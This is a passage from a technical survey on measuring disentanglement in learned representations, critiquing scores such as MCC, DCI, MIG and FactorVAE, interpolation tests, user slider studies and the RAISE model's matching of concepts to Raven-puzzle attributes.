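A null encoder shows what a score is worth when there is nothing to find. For MCC the chance level can be substantial. Each correlation between a random concept and an attribute is zero apart from sampling error, which has a standard deviation of about 1/√n with n images. The assignment then picks out the largest of these errors. Joshi and colleagues estimate the resulting MCC as

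√(2 ln m / n),

where m is the number of concepts. Eight concepts give about 0.29 with 50 images and 0.03 with 5,000.

In their experiments, noise scored much higher than this. A null encoder had an MCC of 0.83 with half as many concepts as samples, and about 0.95 with equally many. The formula values they list for comparison, 0.48 and 0.68, are for ten concepts with 20 and ten samples. They attribute the gap to the formula being inaccurate for small samples, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. With 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42, and the average over matched pairs can't be higher than that. Something else in the set-up probably contributed, such as computing the correlations on only part of the samples.

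Joshi and colleagues also conclude that the chance level depends on the ratio of concepts to samples, m/n, and they call MCC unreliable when this ratio is 0.1 or more. Their formula doesn't quite support this. At a ratio of 0.5, it gives a chance level of 0.48 for ten concepts and 20 samples, but only 0.11 for 500 concepts and 1,000 samples. The ratio is a reasonable warning sign for small tests, but running a null encoder with the same number of concepts and samples is easy and more accurate.

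R² stayed near zero for noise at every sample size tested, because it is computed on samples the predictor hasn't seen. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated when samples were scarce. For real codes, MCC stabilized at about 100 samples and DCI at about 500.

The FactorVAE score has a chance level above zero, even with many images. If the concept with the lowest variance is random, the vote picks the right attribute one time in K, where K is the number of attributes. Julka and colleagues give the chance level as one over the number of concepts instead, but their test had two concepts and two attributes, so it is 0.5 either way. They report scores of 0.55 to 0.67 for codes in which concepts carry both attributes. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, these become 0.10 to 0.34.

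### The checklist and its limits

Joshi and colleagues searched papers from major machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover hidden attributes from data. The most popular score in the 62 papers they found was MCC, which fails all four requirements. 25 papers relied on it, while nine relied on R², two on DCI and none on MIG. Several used no standard score.

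Their checklist for testers comes down to this:

- compare the number of concepts with the number of samples, and don't trust MCC if m/n is above 0.1;
- report every score for a random or constant encoder of the same size;
- find out whether the attributes are correlated and whether there are more or fewer concepts than attributes;
- with equal numbers and independent attributes, use any of the three scores;
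- with correlated attributes, prefer R²;
- with more concepts than attributes, use several scores and compare with a code that has equal numbers;
- don't expect any score that compares variables in pairs to detect an attribute that depends on two others jointly.

The three scores can disagree even when the advice on choosing a score would allow any of them. For the mixed encoder, which has two concepts for two independent attributes, they give 1.0, 0.89 and 0.08. Each is reliable only for the property it measures. R² is robust to correlation largely because it measures the weakest property, whether the information is present, and it can't distinguish a clean code from a mixed one. A claim that one concept carries size and nothing else needs a different test.

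The experiments also leave out much of what testers deal with in practice. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study trained encoders systematically and their categories don't cover discrete attributes, such as shape, or encoders with random output, such as a variational autoencoder's. Their results show that a score can fail, but not how often this happens on real models.

### Information in combinations of concepts

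Mahon and colleagues also use their example of blue and yellow squares and circles to show that an improvement can lower a score. At first, z1 predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each, z2 is noise, and MIG is 0.19. If z2 instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, MIG penalises the new information as duplication and falls to an average of 0.13. SAP, which subtracts the second-best concept's accuracy from the best one's, falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

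Mahon and colleagues also report that the average of DCI disentanglement and completeness falls. This is slightly misleading about disentanglement. If the weights are accuracies above chance, disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.29, and the average falls from 0.50 to 0.32 only because completeness drops from 1 to 0.36.

They also object that most scores measure one concept at a time and so miss information that only a combination of concepts carries. Suppose z0 records whether a square is large, z1 records whether it is bright, and z2 is 1 if exactly one of the two is true. MIG is a perfect 1.0, although size can also be worked out from z1 and z2 together.

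They propose two replacements, both of which begin by matching each attribute to a different concept. Single-neuron classification (SNC) predicts the attribute from bins of its matched concept alone and corrects the accuracy a for the accuracy r expected by chance:

SNC = max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)).

In the example with colours and shapes, SNC rises from 0.25 to 0.45 when z2 improves. Neuron knockout (NK), the removal test described earlier, measures how much accuracy a small neural network loses without the matched concept. For the large and bright squares, removing z0 does not lower accuracy, and the resulting NK of 0 reveals the hidden copy.

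Trained models did poorly on SNC. For a β-VAE on 3D Shapes, the average SNC was 20%, while a linear classifier using the whole code reached 79% and a small neural network 99.8%. For a β-TCVAE on dSprites, the figures were 41%, 50% and 86%. The codes held most of the information about the attributes, but much of it could only be read by combining concepts.

To find out which score is most useful, Mahon and colleagues correlated each one with how well a classifier recognised new combinations of size and shape from the code. Over six models and three datasets, the correlation was 0.85 for SNC, 0.72 for NK, 0.57 for MIG and 0.49 for DCI. But on two of the datasets hardly any model did better than chance, so there was little difference in performance for a score to predict. On 3D Shapes alone, the correlations were 0.85 for SNC, 0.82 for DCI completeness and 0.80 for MIG. With only six models,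 these differences are too small to show which score is best.

### Separate scores for separation and information

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, take a different approach and derive scores directly from logical definitions. One is for modularity, which requires each concept to depend only on its own attribute. If z1 is assigned to size and z2 to brightness, the simplest version adds up the variance that remains when the assigned attribute is fixed:

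Q = E[Var(z1 | s)] + E[Var(z2 | b)].

They convert Q to a score, e^(−Q), which is 1 exactly when the code is modular. For the mixed encoder, Q = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the score is 0.67. A stricter version replaces the variance with the largest distance between any two values.

A constant concept gets a perfect modularity score because it depends on no attribute, so a separate score measures how much information the codes carry about the attributes. One version trains a predictor to recover the attributes from the codes. Another needs no training and checks whether two pictures' codes are closer together than their attributes. If two squares differ by 1 in size but their codes differ by only 0.1, the shortfall is 0.9.

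Zhang and Sugiyama tested these and older scores on constructed codes for three attributes, each with 11 values. The table shows some of their results. A perfect score is always 1.

| Code | Modularity (variance) | Modularity (largest distance) | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, so that every concept is a mixture | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Two blocks with all three attributes, and one clean concept | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
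| Each block has the two attributes it should not have | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean but reordered | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean, multiplied by 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DCI disentanglement can miss mixing within a block. Each number in these blocks is a clean copy of one attribute, so DCI gives a perfect score if the tester evaluates the numbers separately, even though each block as a whole mixes attributes. The MIG values of 1.00 for these codes are puzzling because at least two blocks have complete information about each attribute, so the gap between the best and second-best blocks should be zero.

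Order doesn't matter by the standard used for the two-attribute example, so the clean but reordered code is as good as any. Yet its variance-based modularity is 0.74, lower than the rotated code's 0.80. The new scores work only if the tester already knows which concept belongs to which attribute, so the matching has to come first. The FactorVAE score of 0.00 has a similar cause. The majority vote in Kim and Mnih's definition works for any order and would give 1.0, so the order must have been fixed in advance in this version of the score.

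Scale also affects the scores. Multiplying the mixed encoder's concepts by 0.1 reduces Q from 0.4 to 0.004 and raises modularity from 0.67 to 0.996. The information score would detect this shrinkage, but it also penalises a clean code for a harmless change of units. In the table's test, the clean code multiplied by 0.01 got only 0.18 on the strictest version of that score. Dividing each concept by its standard deviation before scoring, as is done for FactorVAE, would solve most of these problems.

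Only a perfect score has a guaranteed meaning, and trained models don't get one. On 3D Shapes, four kinds of variational autoencoder all had a variance-based modularity between 0.94 and 0.96, while their DCI disentanglement ranged from 0.35 to 0.69. Zhang and Sugiyama read the small differences in modularity as a sign that none of the training methods separates attributes reliably. Those differences may also reflect the scale of the score, on which the random code in the table gets 0.78. These modularity scores are hard to interpret without a null encoder's score on the same pictures.

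## Changing one latent concept and decoding the result

Interpolation shows how changing one latent concept affects the decoded image. The tester changes that concept in steps, holds the others fixed and decodes each step into an image. An association matrix and the scores computed from it don't show this effect, because they describe codes that the encoder produced from test images. Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* that researchers comparing models have often resorted to judging interpolated images by eye.

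### The procedure

1. Choose the starting images, preferably at random, and encode each one.
2. Choose a concept, a range of values for it and a number of steps.
3. At each step, replace that concept's value and keep all the others as they were.
4. Decode every resulting code.
5. Compare the decoded images with the decoded image of the unchanged code. Comparing them with the original picture would mix in the model's ordinary reconstruction errors.

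Papers usually show the result as a grid with one row per concept and one column per step, as in RAISE's interpolation figures. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) includes such a grid for 3D Shapes. Only the viewing angle changes in one row, but several attributes change at once in another, so the code isn't yet disentangled.

In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) describe three ways to set the range. It can be the same fixed range everywhere, centred on the image's own mean μ with a width proportional to its spread σ, or centred on μ with one width for all images and concepts. They found the centred ranges better at identifying concepts that carry information, because a fixed range can miss the values the encoder uses when μ is far from zero.

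Tying the width of the range to σ makes concepts hard to compare because precise concepts have a small σ. With a range of three σ on either side, a concept with σ = 0.2 moves by at most 0.6, while a concept that is pure noise, with σ = 1, moves by up to 3. Using the same width for every concept avoids this problem. Taking more steps helps catch abrupt changes but requires more decoding.

### Encoder tests and decoder tests

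The mixed encoder from the two-attribute example has z1 = (2s + b)/√5 and z2 = (s + 2b)/√5. Its decoder recovers size and brightness as s = √5(2z1 − z2)/3 and b = √5(2z2 − z1)/3. Starting from square A and changing only z1 gives these squares:

| z1 | z2 | Decoded size | Decoded brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.89 | −0.49 | 1.25 |
| 1.12 (square A) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.12 | 0.89 | 2.49 | −0.25 |

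Raising z1 by 1 raises size by 1.49 and lowers brightness by 0.75, so the square gets darker as it grows. But z1 correlates positively with both attributes, at 0.89 for size and 0.45 for brightness. Someone who relied on the association matrix would therefore expect the square to get brighter.

This happens because z1 and z2 have a correlation of 0.8. Test squares with a z1 higher by 1 have a z2 higher by 0.8 on average, and the higher z2 turns the 0.75 fall in brightness into a rise of 0.45. Interpolation holds z2 fixed, so brightness falls by 0.75.

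The linear rules that predict the attributes from the whole code have the right coefficients for z1, 1.49 and −0.75, because the rules and the decoder both undo the encoder. A trained decoder may not undo it exactly. Suppose an encoder stores size in both z1 and z3, but the decoder uses only z1. The association matrix then shows two perfect size concepts, although changing z3 doesn't change the picture. If the decoder instead uses the average of the two, changing either one alone by 1 changes size by half as much as it should.

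An encoder can also look worse than its decoder. Matthes and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of two balls, using a decoder that draws one ball from each half of the code and adds the two images. They then varied the true attributes one at a time and encoded each picture. As one ball moved steadily across the scene, the code jumped partway through. Such a jump has to happen somewhere, because either half of the code can describe either ball. The decoded images matched the true ones throughout, so they did not show the jump.

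### How the pictures can mislead

Two or three starting images are easy to print but may not show the side effects of changing a concept. *LCIP* (2026) illustrates the separation of its code with two selected handwritten digits, though it also reports a numerical test on held-out images. If changing a concept disturbs a second attribute in 20% of starting images, the problem will be absent from both of two random images 64% of the time, from all of five 33% of the time, and from all of 20 about 1% of the time. Hand-picked images can be worse, since people tend to pick the ones that look convincing.

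The effect of changing a concept can also depend on the rest of the picture. Matthes and colleagues describe a scene in which a small ball can disappear behind a large one. While it is hidden, changing its position doesn't change the picture. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) used curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. When the wave was nearly flat, people couldn't see changes in its frequency.

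If the images in a row are identical, the decoder may not use the concept, the range of values may be too narrow, or the attribute may not be visible in this picture. Testing more starting images and a wider range helps distinguish these explanations.

Changing a concept over too wide a range can give the decoder codes unlike any it was trained on. This can happen even when each concept stays within its usual values. In the mixed code, z1 = 2 and z2 = −2 are each only two standard deviations from average, but together they describe a square that is 4.5 standard deviations larger and darker than average. The exact formulas still work for such a square, but a trained decoder has had no examples like it. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, show this problem in a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes. Codes near the middle of a straight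 line between the codes of two images decoded into pictures with blurry, unrealistic shadows. Codes on a curved path that stayed close to the codes of real images did not produce these shadows.

The layout of images affects what people notice. Ross and colleagues asked people to judge the value of an attribute from rows of dSprites images. People were almost always right about vertical position but did badly on horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. They also confused the lowest and highest rotations, which look almost the same.

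Discrete attributes such as shape cause a different problem. If a continuous concept encodes shape, it must change from "square" to "ellipse" somewhere in its range, and the decoder may draw blends there that are neither. The sequence can look smooth and convincing even though the blends have no correct value for shape. A grid with only a few steps may skip them. In Ross and colleagues' study, one person exploring a model of handwritten digits labelled one of its latent numbers "3-5-blob".

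### Blocks of numbers

When a concept is a block of 32 numbers, changing the block along a straight line shows the effect of only one of infinitely many directions. The same problem can occur with just two numbers. Leeb and colleagues' β-VAE encoded the ten floor hues of 3D Shapes as ten clusters in the plane of two latent numbers, so changing one of the two shows only the hues that lie along a single line through that plane.

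The tester can instead replace the whole block with the corresponding block from another image. *MAGIK* (2025) does this in a grid where each picture combines the scene block of one image with the object block of another. It concludes that the blocks are separate because the object block controls only the object's identity. But the scene block also determines the object's position. Whether this counts as mixing depends on whether position belongs to the scene or to the object, which the tester should decide before looking at the grid.

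Another option is to estimate a direction for each attribute, as Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) do in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*. They encode many images that share one value of an attribute and find the direction in which the codes vary least, then repeat this with other values and take the direction that fits best overall. For AVAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder, MIG on 3D Shapes was 0.08 for the individual latent numbers and 0.67 for the estimated directions. Pictures decoded along these directions showed almost no mixing, though object colour changed slightly with shape.

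However, moving the code along the direction used to read an attribute can change other attributes too. For the mixed encoder, this method gives (2, −1)/√5 as the direction for size, which is correct for reading because 2z1 − z2 doesn't depend on brightness. But moving the code one unit in this direction raises size by 1.67 and lowers brightness by 1.33, which is worse than changing z1 alone. To change only size, the tester must move the code along (2, 1).

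The same direction works for both reading an attribute and changing it only if the directions for different attributes are at right angles. In the mixed code, the directions for size and brightness are 37 degrees apart. Saha and colleagues report the angles, which for AVAE are all close to 90 degrees.

### Measuring the decoded images

Most of these problems become manageable if the tester measures every attribute in every decoded image. The tester can train a predictor on computer-drawn pictures with recorded attributes, then apply it to the decoded images. If the drawing program is available, the tester can also adjust its settings until its picture matches the decoded image, and read off the settings. Measuring simple attributes may require no training. Matthes and colleagues located the two balls in each reconstructed image by computing their centres of mass. When nobody knows the true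 attributes, a vision-language model can be used to assess the decoded images.

A convenient measure of how much changing concept c affects attribute a is

E(a, c) = √(½ · mean of (a_after − a_before)²) / SD(a),

where the tester gives c a new value drawn at random from its values on the test images, and takes the mean over many starting images. The factor of ½ gives a clean concept a value of 1 for its own attribute.

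| Concept changed | Effect on size | Effect on brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean z1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean z2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed z1 | 1.49, same direction | 0.75, opposite direction |
| Mixed z2 | 0.75, opposite direction | 1.49, same direction |

An evaluation should report both the intended and the unintended change, since a concept may have no unintended effects simply because the decoder ignores it. Squaring the changes before averaging them prevents a concept that brightens half of the squares and darkens the other half by the same amount from having a measured effect of zero. The spread over starting images shows whether there are a few large failures despite a small average.

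The tester should also check the predictor for errors. If the predictor measures a brightness effect of 0.05 between true pairs of squares that differ only in size, an unintended brightness effect of 0.06 in decoded images is no evidence of mixing. The tester should also run the predictor on unedited reconstructions of images with known attributes. A shape classifier whose only labels are "square", "ellipse" and "heart" will assign one of them to a blend of shapes, so it should have a "none of these" option.

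Lang and colleagues automate interpolation over a whole dataset. For each image and each latent number, their method decodes L equally spaced values, with the other latent numbers set to random draws from the encoder's output distribution for that image. It then computes the variance of every output feature over the L decoded versions and averages this over all images. If the decoder is roughly linear over the range, then

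variance of feature j ≈ (slope of feature j in concept k)² × variance of the L values.

Five values from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.625. If the features are size and brightness, changing the mixed z1 across these values gives variances of 1.39 for size and 0.35 for brightness. The 4-to-1 ratio shows the mixing, but not that brightness falls as size rises, because variance is the same whether a feature rises or falls.

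For images, this method uses pixels as features, so it shows where the picture changes but not which attribute changes. Enlarging a square and moving it can affect many of the same pixels. Using measured attributes as the features would solve this. Either way, the method takes considerable computation, since changing ten concepts in ten steps each for 10,000 images requires decoding a million images. Lang and colleagues also have a version for the encoder. This version predicts each latent number from the input features with a linear rule and separates the features that several latent numbers share from those specific to one.

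### Swapping blocks in a model of driving skill

Measured interventions also work for models that don't produce images. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAIL, a model trained on 1,545 laps that 95 people drove in a racing simulator. SAIL gives each driver a code with six blocks for subskills such as vehicle handling and gaze control, and uses the code to predict how that person will drive. Training sometimes replaces one block with another driver's, and SAIL must then produce driving that matches the other driver on that subskill alone.

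Schrum and colleagues test the result with two metrics, which correspond roughly to an encoder test and a decoder test. The alignment ratio compares how well a block predicts the measures of its own subskill with how well it predicts those of other subskills. The targeted change index measures whether swapping one block between drivers changes the predicted driving mainly in the features of that block's subskill. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

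| Model (racing) | Alignment ratio | Targeted change index |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 | 0.93 |
| SAIL trained without swaps | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder with linear constraints | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.05 | 0.78 |

The autoencoder with linear constraints uses the subskill measures during training, and its blocks predict them well. But swapping its blocks has less selective effects than swapping the plain autoencoder's blocks, which predict the measures poorly. This agrees with Schrum and colleagues' warning that changing a latent trained on labels may not produce the expected change in behaviour.

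Schrum and colleagues also conclude that training without swaps substantially lowers all of their measures of interpretability. The alignment ratio does fall substantially, but the fall in targeted change from 0.93 to 0.89 is smaller than the standard errors of 0.06 and 0.10. In a small second dataset on baseball batting, SAIL's targeted change index was 0.146, practically the same as the other models' 0.128 to 0.144. They give no formula for this index, only a verbal description, so it is hard to tell why the values are so much lower than in racing.

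### Decoding and encoding again

Leeb and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention without a separate predictor. They change one latent number, decode the image and encode it again with the model's own encoder. Their latent response matrix is

M(j, k)² = ½ E[(h_k(z′) − h_k(z))²],

where z is a random code, z′ is the same code with a new random value for latent number j, and h_k is the value of latent number k after decoding and encoding. If M(j, j) is close to 0, the change left no trace that the encoder could detect, which usually means that the decoder ignores this number. A value close to 1 means that the encoder recovered the change fully. Large values for two different latent numbers in both directions suggest treating them as one block, as with the sine and cosine of an angle.

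None of this requires known attributes. When they are available, Leeb and colleagues compute a second matrix, M*(c, j), which takes the new values of latent number j only from images that differ in attribute c alone. From this they derive the causal disentanglement score,

CDS = Σⱼ max_c M*(c, j) / Σⱼ Σ_c M*(c, j),

and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Leeb and colleagues' clearest finding comes from a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latent numbers, trained on 3D Shapes. The predictor weights used to compute DCI linked latent number 4 to the object's scale. In the response matrix, changing number 20 strongly affected number 4, but not the reverse. They conclude that number 20 controls scale and also influences shape through number 4, which only correlates with scale. A tester relying on the weights could have picked number 4 to resize the object.

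They compared the scores on eight models, with either 12 or 24 latent numbers:

| β | CDS (12 / 24) | DCI disentanglement (12 / 24) | MIG (12 / 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.36 / 0.58 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.21 / 0.20 |

All three scores rise with β, so this comparison doesn't show which is most accurate. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI scores are lower than CDS scores because DCI counts accidental correlations as mixing. Differences between the formulas may also contribute to this gap. If a concept's weights are split 2 to 1 between two attributes, the CDS formula gives 0.33 and the usual entropy formula for DCI gives 0.08.

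The method can miss errors because it measures changes with the model's own encoder. In the two-attribute example, decoding a code and encoding the result returns the same code, so the latent response matrix is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere for both the clean and the mixed encoder. The second matrix does detect the mixing, provided the starting values also come from images that differ in only one attribute. But its entries for the mixed encoder are then 0.89 and 0.45, the same as the correlations, and they don't show that raising z1 lowers brightness. (The printed formula draws the starting code from the whole reference distribution, which would give even the clean encoder a CDS of 0. The reported scores probably come from a version with matched starting values.) Measuring the attributes in the decoded image instead of re-encoding it avoids this problem.

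Zhou and colleagues proposed a score that uses only the decoder, although Leeb and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing score took the decoder into account. The score fixes one latent number at each of several values, generates images while the others vary, and checks whether the resulting sets have the same topology, meaning the same number and kind of holes. On the surface of a cylinder, for example, fixing the height leaves a circle and fixing the angle leaves a line. If one latent number mixes height and angle, the topology can differ from one value to the next. The score wouldn't help with the two-attribute example, because fixing z1 leaves a line of squares without holes for both encoders.

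### Letting people move the controls

Ross and colleagues tested whether people can use the concepts. Each participant saw a starting image and a target, and had a slider for each latent number. Each slider ran from the lowest to the highest value of its latent number on held-out images, and moving it immediately changed the decoded image. On dSprites, the task was complete when the decoded image and the target agreed on 90% of the pixels that were white in at least one of them. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

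Fifteen people did this for dSprites and another 15 for the curves made from a line and a sine wave. Each person tried five targets with each of three models: a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a model whose sliders controlled the true attributes. Participants rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Data | Model | Targets completed | Difficulty | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
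| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | True attributes | 75% | 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Curves | VAE | 63% | 4.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Curves | True attributes | 83% | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Completion rates rank the models in the same order as DCI and MIG, but the gaps between models differ. The dSprites VAE is barely better than the plain autoencoder by MIG, yet people completed more than three times as many targets with the VAE. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but people found the one for curves much easier. Interviews in a small pilot study suggest that the sliders explain this difference. The VAE for curves had separate sliders for the line's slope and height, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found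 confusing.

People missed a quarter of the dSprites targets even when the sliders controlled the true attributes, so the completion rate also reflects dexterity and the time limit. A model's completion rate should be compared with the rate people reach using true-attribute sliders, rather than with 100%.

Ross and colleagues ran a second task with static pictures. People saw either rows of interpolated images or groups of examples, then judged whether a latent number was low, medium or high in a new image. This task didn't reliably separate the models. On the curves, people who saw groups of examples were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and only 65% for the true attributes. The autoencoder's examples were so similar within each group that people could match them without understanding anything, while some true attributes, such as the phase of the wave, look the same at both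 ends of their range. Researchers don't use interpolation figures in quite this way, but the result is a good reason not to rank models by such figures alone.

The slider task also works where DCI and MIG don't, because it needs no recorded attributes. On handwritten digits, people completed 38% of targets with a plain autoencoder, 62% with a β-TCVAE and 73% with a model that had a separate control for the digit. Each model had five controls, all or most of them continuous. Ross and colleagues excluded participants who completed no targets in this experiment. With ten controls, this left 42% of participants for the plain autoencoder and 88% for the model with a digit control, so the true gap between the two models is probably larger than their reported completion rates of 35% and 71% suggest.

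People might succeed at this task by trial and error, without understanding what the sliders do. Participants did this with the plain autoencoder, moving one slider after another and watching the agreement score. With the clearer models, they described what the sliders did and improved most consistently from the early targets to the later ones. Ross and colleagues expect larger codes, with dozens or hundreds of sliders, to overwhelm people, and suggest letting them label the sliders or work with a small group at a time.

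## How RAISE matched its concepts to puzzle attributes

RAISE fills in missing panels of visual puzzles, and Shi and colleagues checked its latent concepts against the attributes that the puzzle rules govern. They published correspondence matrices, interpolated images and a test with deliberately altered pictures, and concluded that RAISE learned independent concepts in most of the layouts they tried. The matrices are probably the weakest part of this evidence, because the labels used to produce them are also used to train the model.

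### The puzzles

John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed Raven's Progressive Matrices in 1936 as a nonverbal test of reasoning. Each puzzle is a grid of pictures with the bottom-right one missing, and the person infers it from how the others change. For example, the shapes in every row might grow from left to right while their colour stays the same.

In RAVEN, each attribute that matters for the answer follows one of four rules along the rows:

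- constant: all three pictures in a row have the same value;
- progression: the value rises or falls by one or two steps from each picture to the next;
- arithmetic: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two;
- distribute three: every row contains the same three values in a different order.

Guessing among the eight candidates would solve 12.5% of the puzzles on average. When Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN in 2019, college students solved 84% of the puzzles they tried, and 95% of those in Center, the simplest layout, which has one object in the middle of each picture. The best computer vision model the team trained solved 60%.

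Models that choose among candidates can also sometimes find the right answer in RAVEN without using the grid. Each wrong answer differs from the right one in an attribute, so the right answer tends to be the candidate that has the most in common with the others. A second version of the dataset, I-RAVEN, has candidates without this bias. RAISE avoids the problem by generating the missing picture, and its training never involves the candidates. To measure its accuracy, Shi and colleagues encode the eight candidates and select the one whose code is closest to the predicted code.

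### From eight pictures to the ninth

RAISE's encoder turns each picture into eight latent concepts of eight numbers each. It processes each picture without information about the rest of the grid.

For each concept, RAISE then arranges the blocks from the eight given pictures in a three-by-three table, with zeros in the empty place. One network summarises the rows of this table and another the columns. A third uses both summaries to compute a probability for each of four "atomic rules", which are small networks with their own learned parameters. All concepts and puzzles share the same four rules, but RAISE selects one for each concept in each puzzle. The selected network fills in the missing block, and the decoder draws the missing picture from the eight completed blocks. If one concept carries size and another carries colour, RAISE can continue a progression in size while keeping colour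 constant.

During training the missing picture is available, so RAISE can also compute a second set of probabilities by testing how well each rule predicts the true block:

π̃ₖ ∝ πₖ exp(−‖z − hₖ‖² / 2σ²).

Here πₖ is the probability of rule k based on the eight given pictures, hₖ is the block rule k predicts, z is the block the encoder computes from the true picture, and σ is 0.1. The small σ makes the test strict. If one rule's squared error is 0.1 larger than another's, its probability falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to the other.

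The basic training objective rewards accurate drawing, accurate prediction of the missing blocks, and agreement between the two sets of probabilities. It has no term for size or colour, and nothing in it prevents a concept from encoding both.

### How RAISE computes the matrix

Shi and colleagues therefore add rule labels for some puzzles. The label [2, 1, 3] means that the first attribute follows rule 2, the second follows rule 1 and the third follows rule 3. To train on such a label, RAISE needs to know which concept should follow which entry, and the correspondence matrix M supplies this. Out of all permitted matrices, RAISE uses the one that maximises

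L = ½ Σₐ Σ_c M(a, c) log[π(c, vₐ) + π̃(c, vₐ)],

where vₐ is the rule that attribute a follows according to the label, and π(c, vₐ) and π̃(c, vₐ) are the two probabilities of that rule for concept c. The constraints are those of the assignment problem described earlier, and a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm finds the best matrix for a batch of puzzles.

Suppose that concept 7 always gives a probability of 0.9 to the rule that colour really follows, while concept 3 gives it 0.3. The logarithms are −0.11 and −1.20, so pairing colour with concept 7 adds more to the total.

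The sum inside the logarithm is odd. Shi and colleagues describe L as a log-likelihood, which can't be greater than zero, but the printed formula gives ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 for each attribute when both probabilities are 1. An average of two log-likelihoods, ½(log π + log π̃), would explain the factor of ½ and have a maximum of zero. The two versions can rank concepts differently. For example, a concept with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and one with 0.5 and 0.5 both get 0 from the printed formula, but the average gives −1.20 and −0.69, which ranks the second higher. The difference probably has little effect on the final matrices, because training pushes the two probabilities together, and both formulas give the same pairing once the probabilities are equal.

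Three attributes can change under the rules in the Center layout: type (the kind of shape), size and colour. With eight concepts, there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to pair each attribute with a different concept. RAVEN's records seem to include a fourth rule for Center, covering number and position, because the dataset's average of 6.29 rules per puzzle is possible only if each part of a layout has four rules. In Center, this fourth rule can only be "constant", since there is always one object in the same place. Including it in the matrix would give 1,680 possible pairings, and a redundant concept that never changed would fit it perfectly.

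### What the interpolations and altered puzzles add

The interpolation figures show the pictures decoded after changing one concept of a starting picture at a time. The matrix for that layout appears next to them. Shi and colleagues write that in most configurations RAISE learns independent concepts and the matrix "accurately reflects" which concept belongs to which attribute. They give no score for this accuracy, so the reader has to compare the 1s in the matrix with the visible changes in the pictures.

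This comparison has some value because the decoder produces the same interpolations whichever concept the matrix M assigns to colour. If changing concept 7 alters only the colour, that is evidence about the decoder that rule labels could not provide. But each row shows only one path through a block of eight numbers, from one starting picture, so side effects may not show up.

The odd-one-out test checks the encoder and the learned rules. Shi and colleagues put a rule-breaking picture into a finished puzzle, then compare the codes RAISE predicts for each concept with those of the actual pictures. In their example, the altered picture has the wrong colour, and the large error appears in concept 7, the concept assigned to colour in the matrix.

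This is better evidence than the matrix alone, because a change in colour could have produced the largest error in any of the eight concepts. If all eight had been equally likely, concept 7 would have had the largest error by chance one time in eight. The matrix is needed only to name concept 7.

However, a large error in the right concept doesn't rule out mixing. With the mixed encoder from the two-attribute example, making a square brighter by one standard deviation changes z2 by 0.89 and z1 by 0.45. The larger error is in z2, the concept matched to brightness, as it would be for a clean encoder, but the smaller error in z1 shows the mixing. A tester therefore has to check the errors in the other concepts too, and compare them with RAISE's errors on unaltered puzzles.

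A third experiment gives less direct evidence of separation. Shi and colleagues withheld some combinations of rule and attribute from training and tested RAISE on puzzles that contained them. RAISE kept relatively high accuracy in the two layouts they tried. A Transformer that predicts the missing picture from a single undivided code for each picture fell from 98.4% on ordinary Center puzzles to 12.1% on Center puzzles with the withheld combinations, no better than guessing. The result fits the claim of separation, because applying a familiar rule to a new attribute should be easier if each attribute has its own concept and all concepts share the same rules. But PrAE, a solver with more prior knowledge built in by its designers, scored 99.8% on the same Center test, so the result isn't specific to learned concepts.

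### Why the matrix is not an independent test

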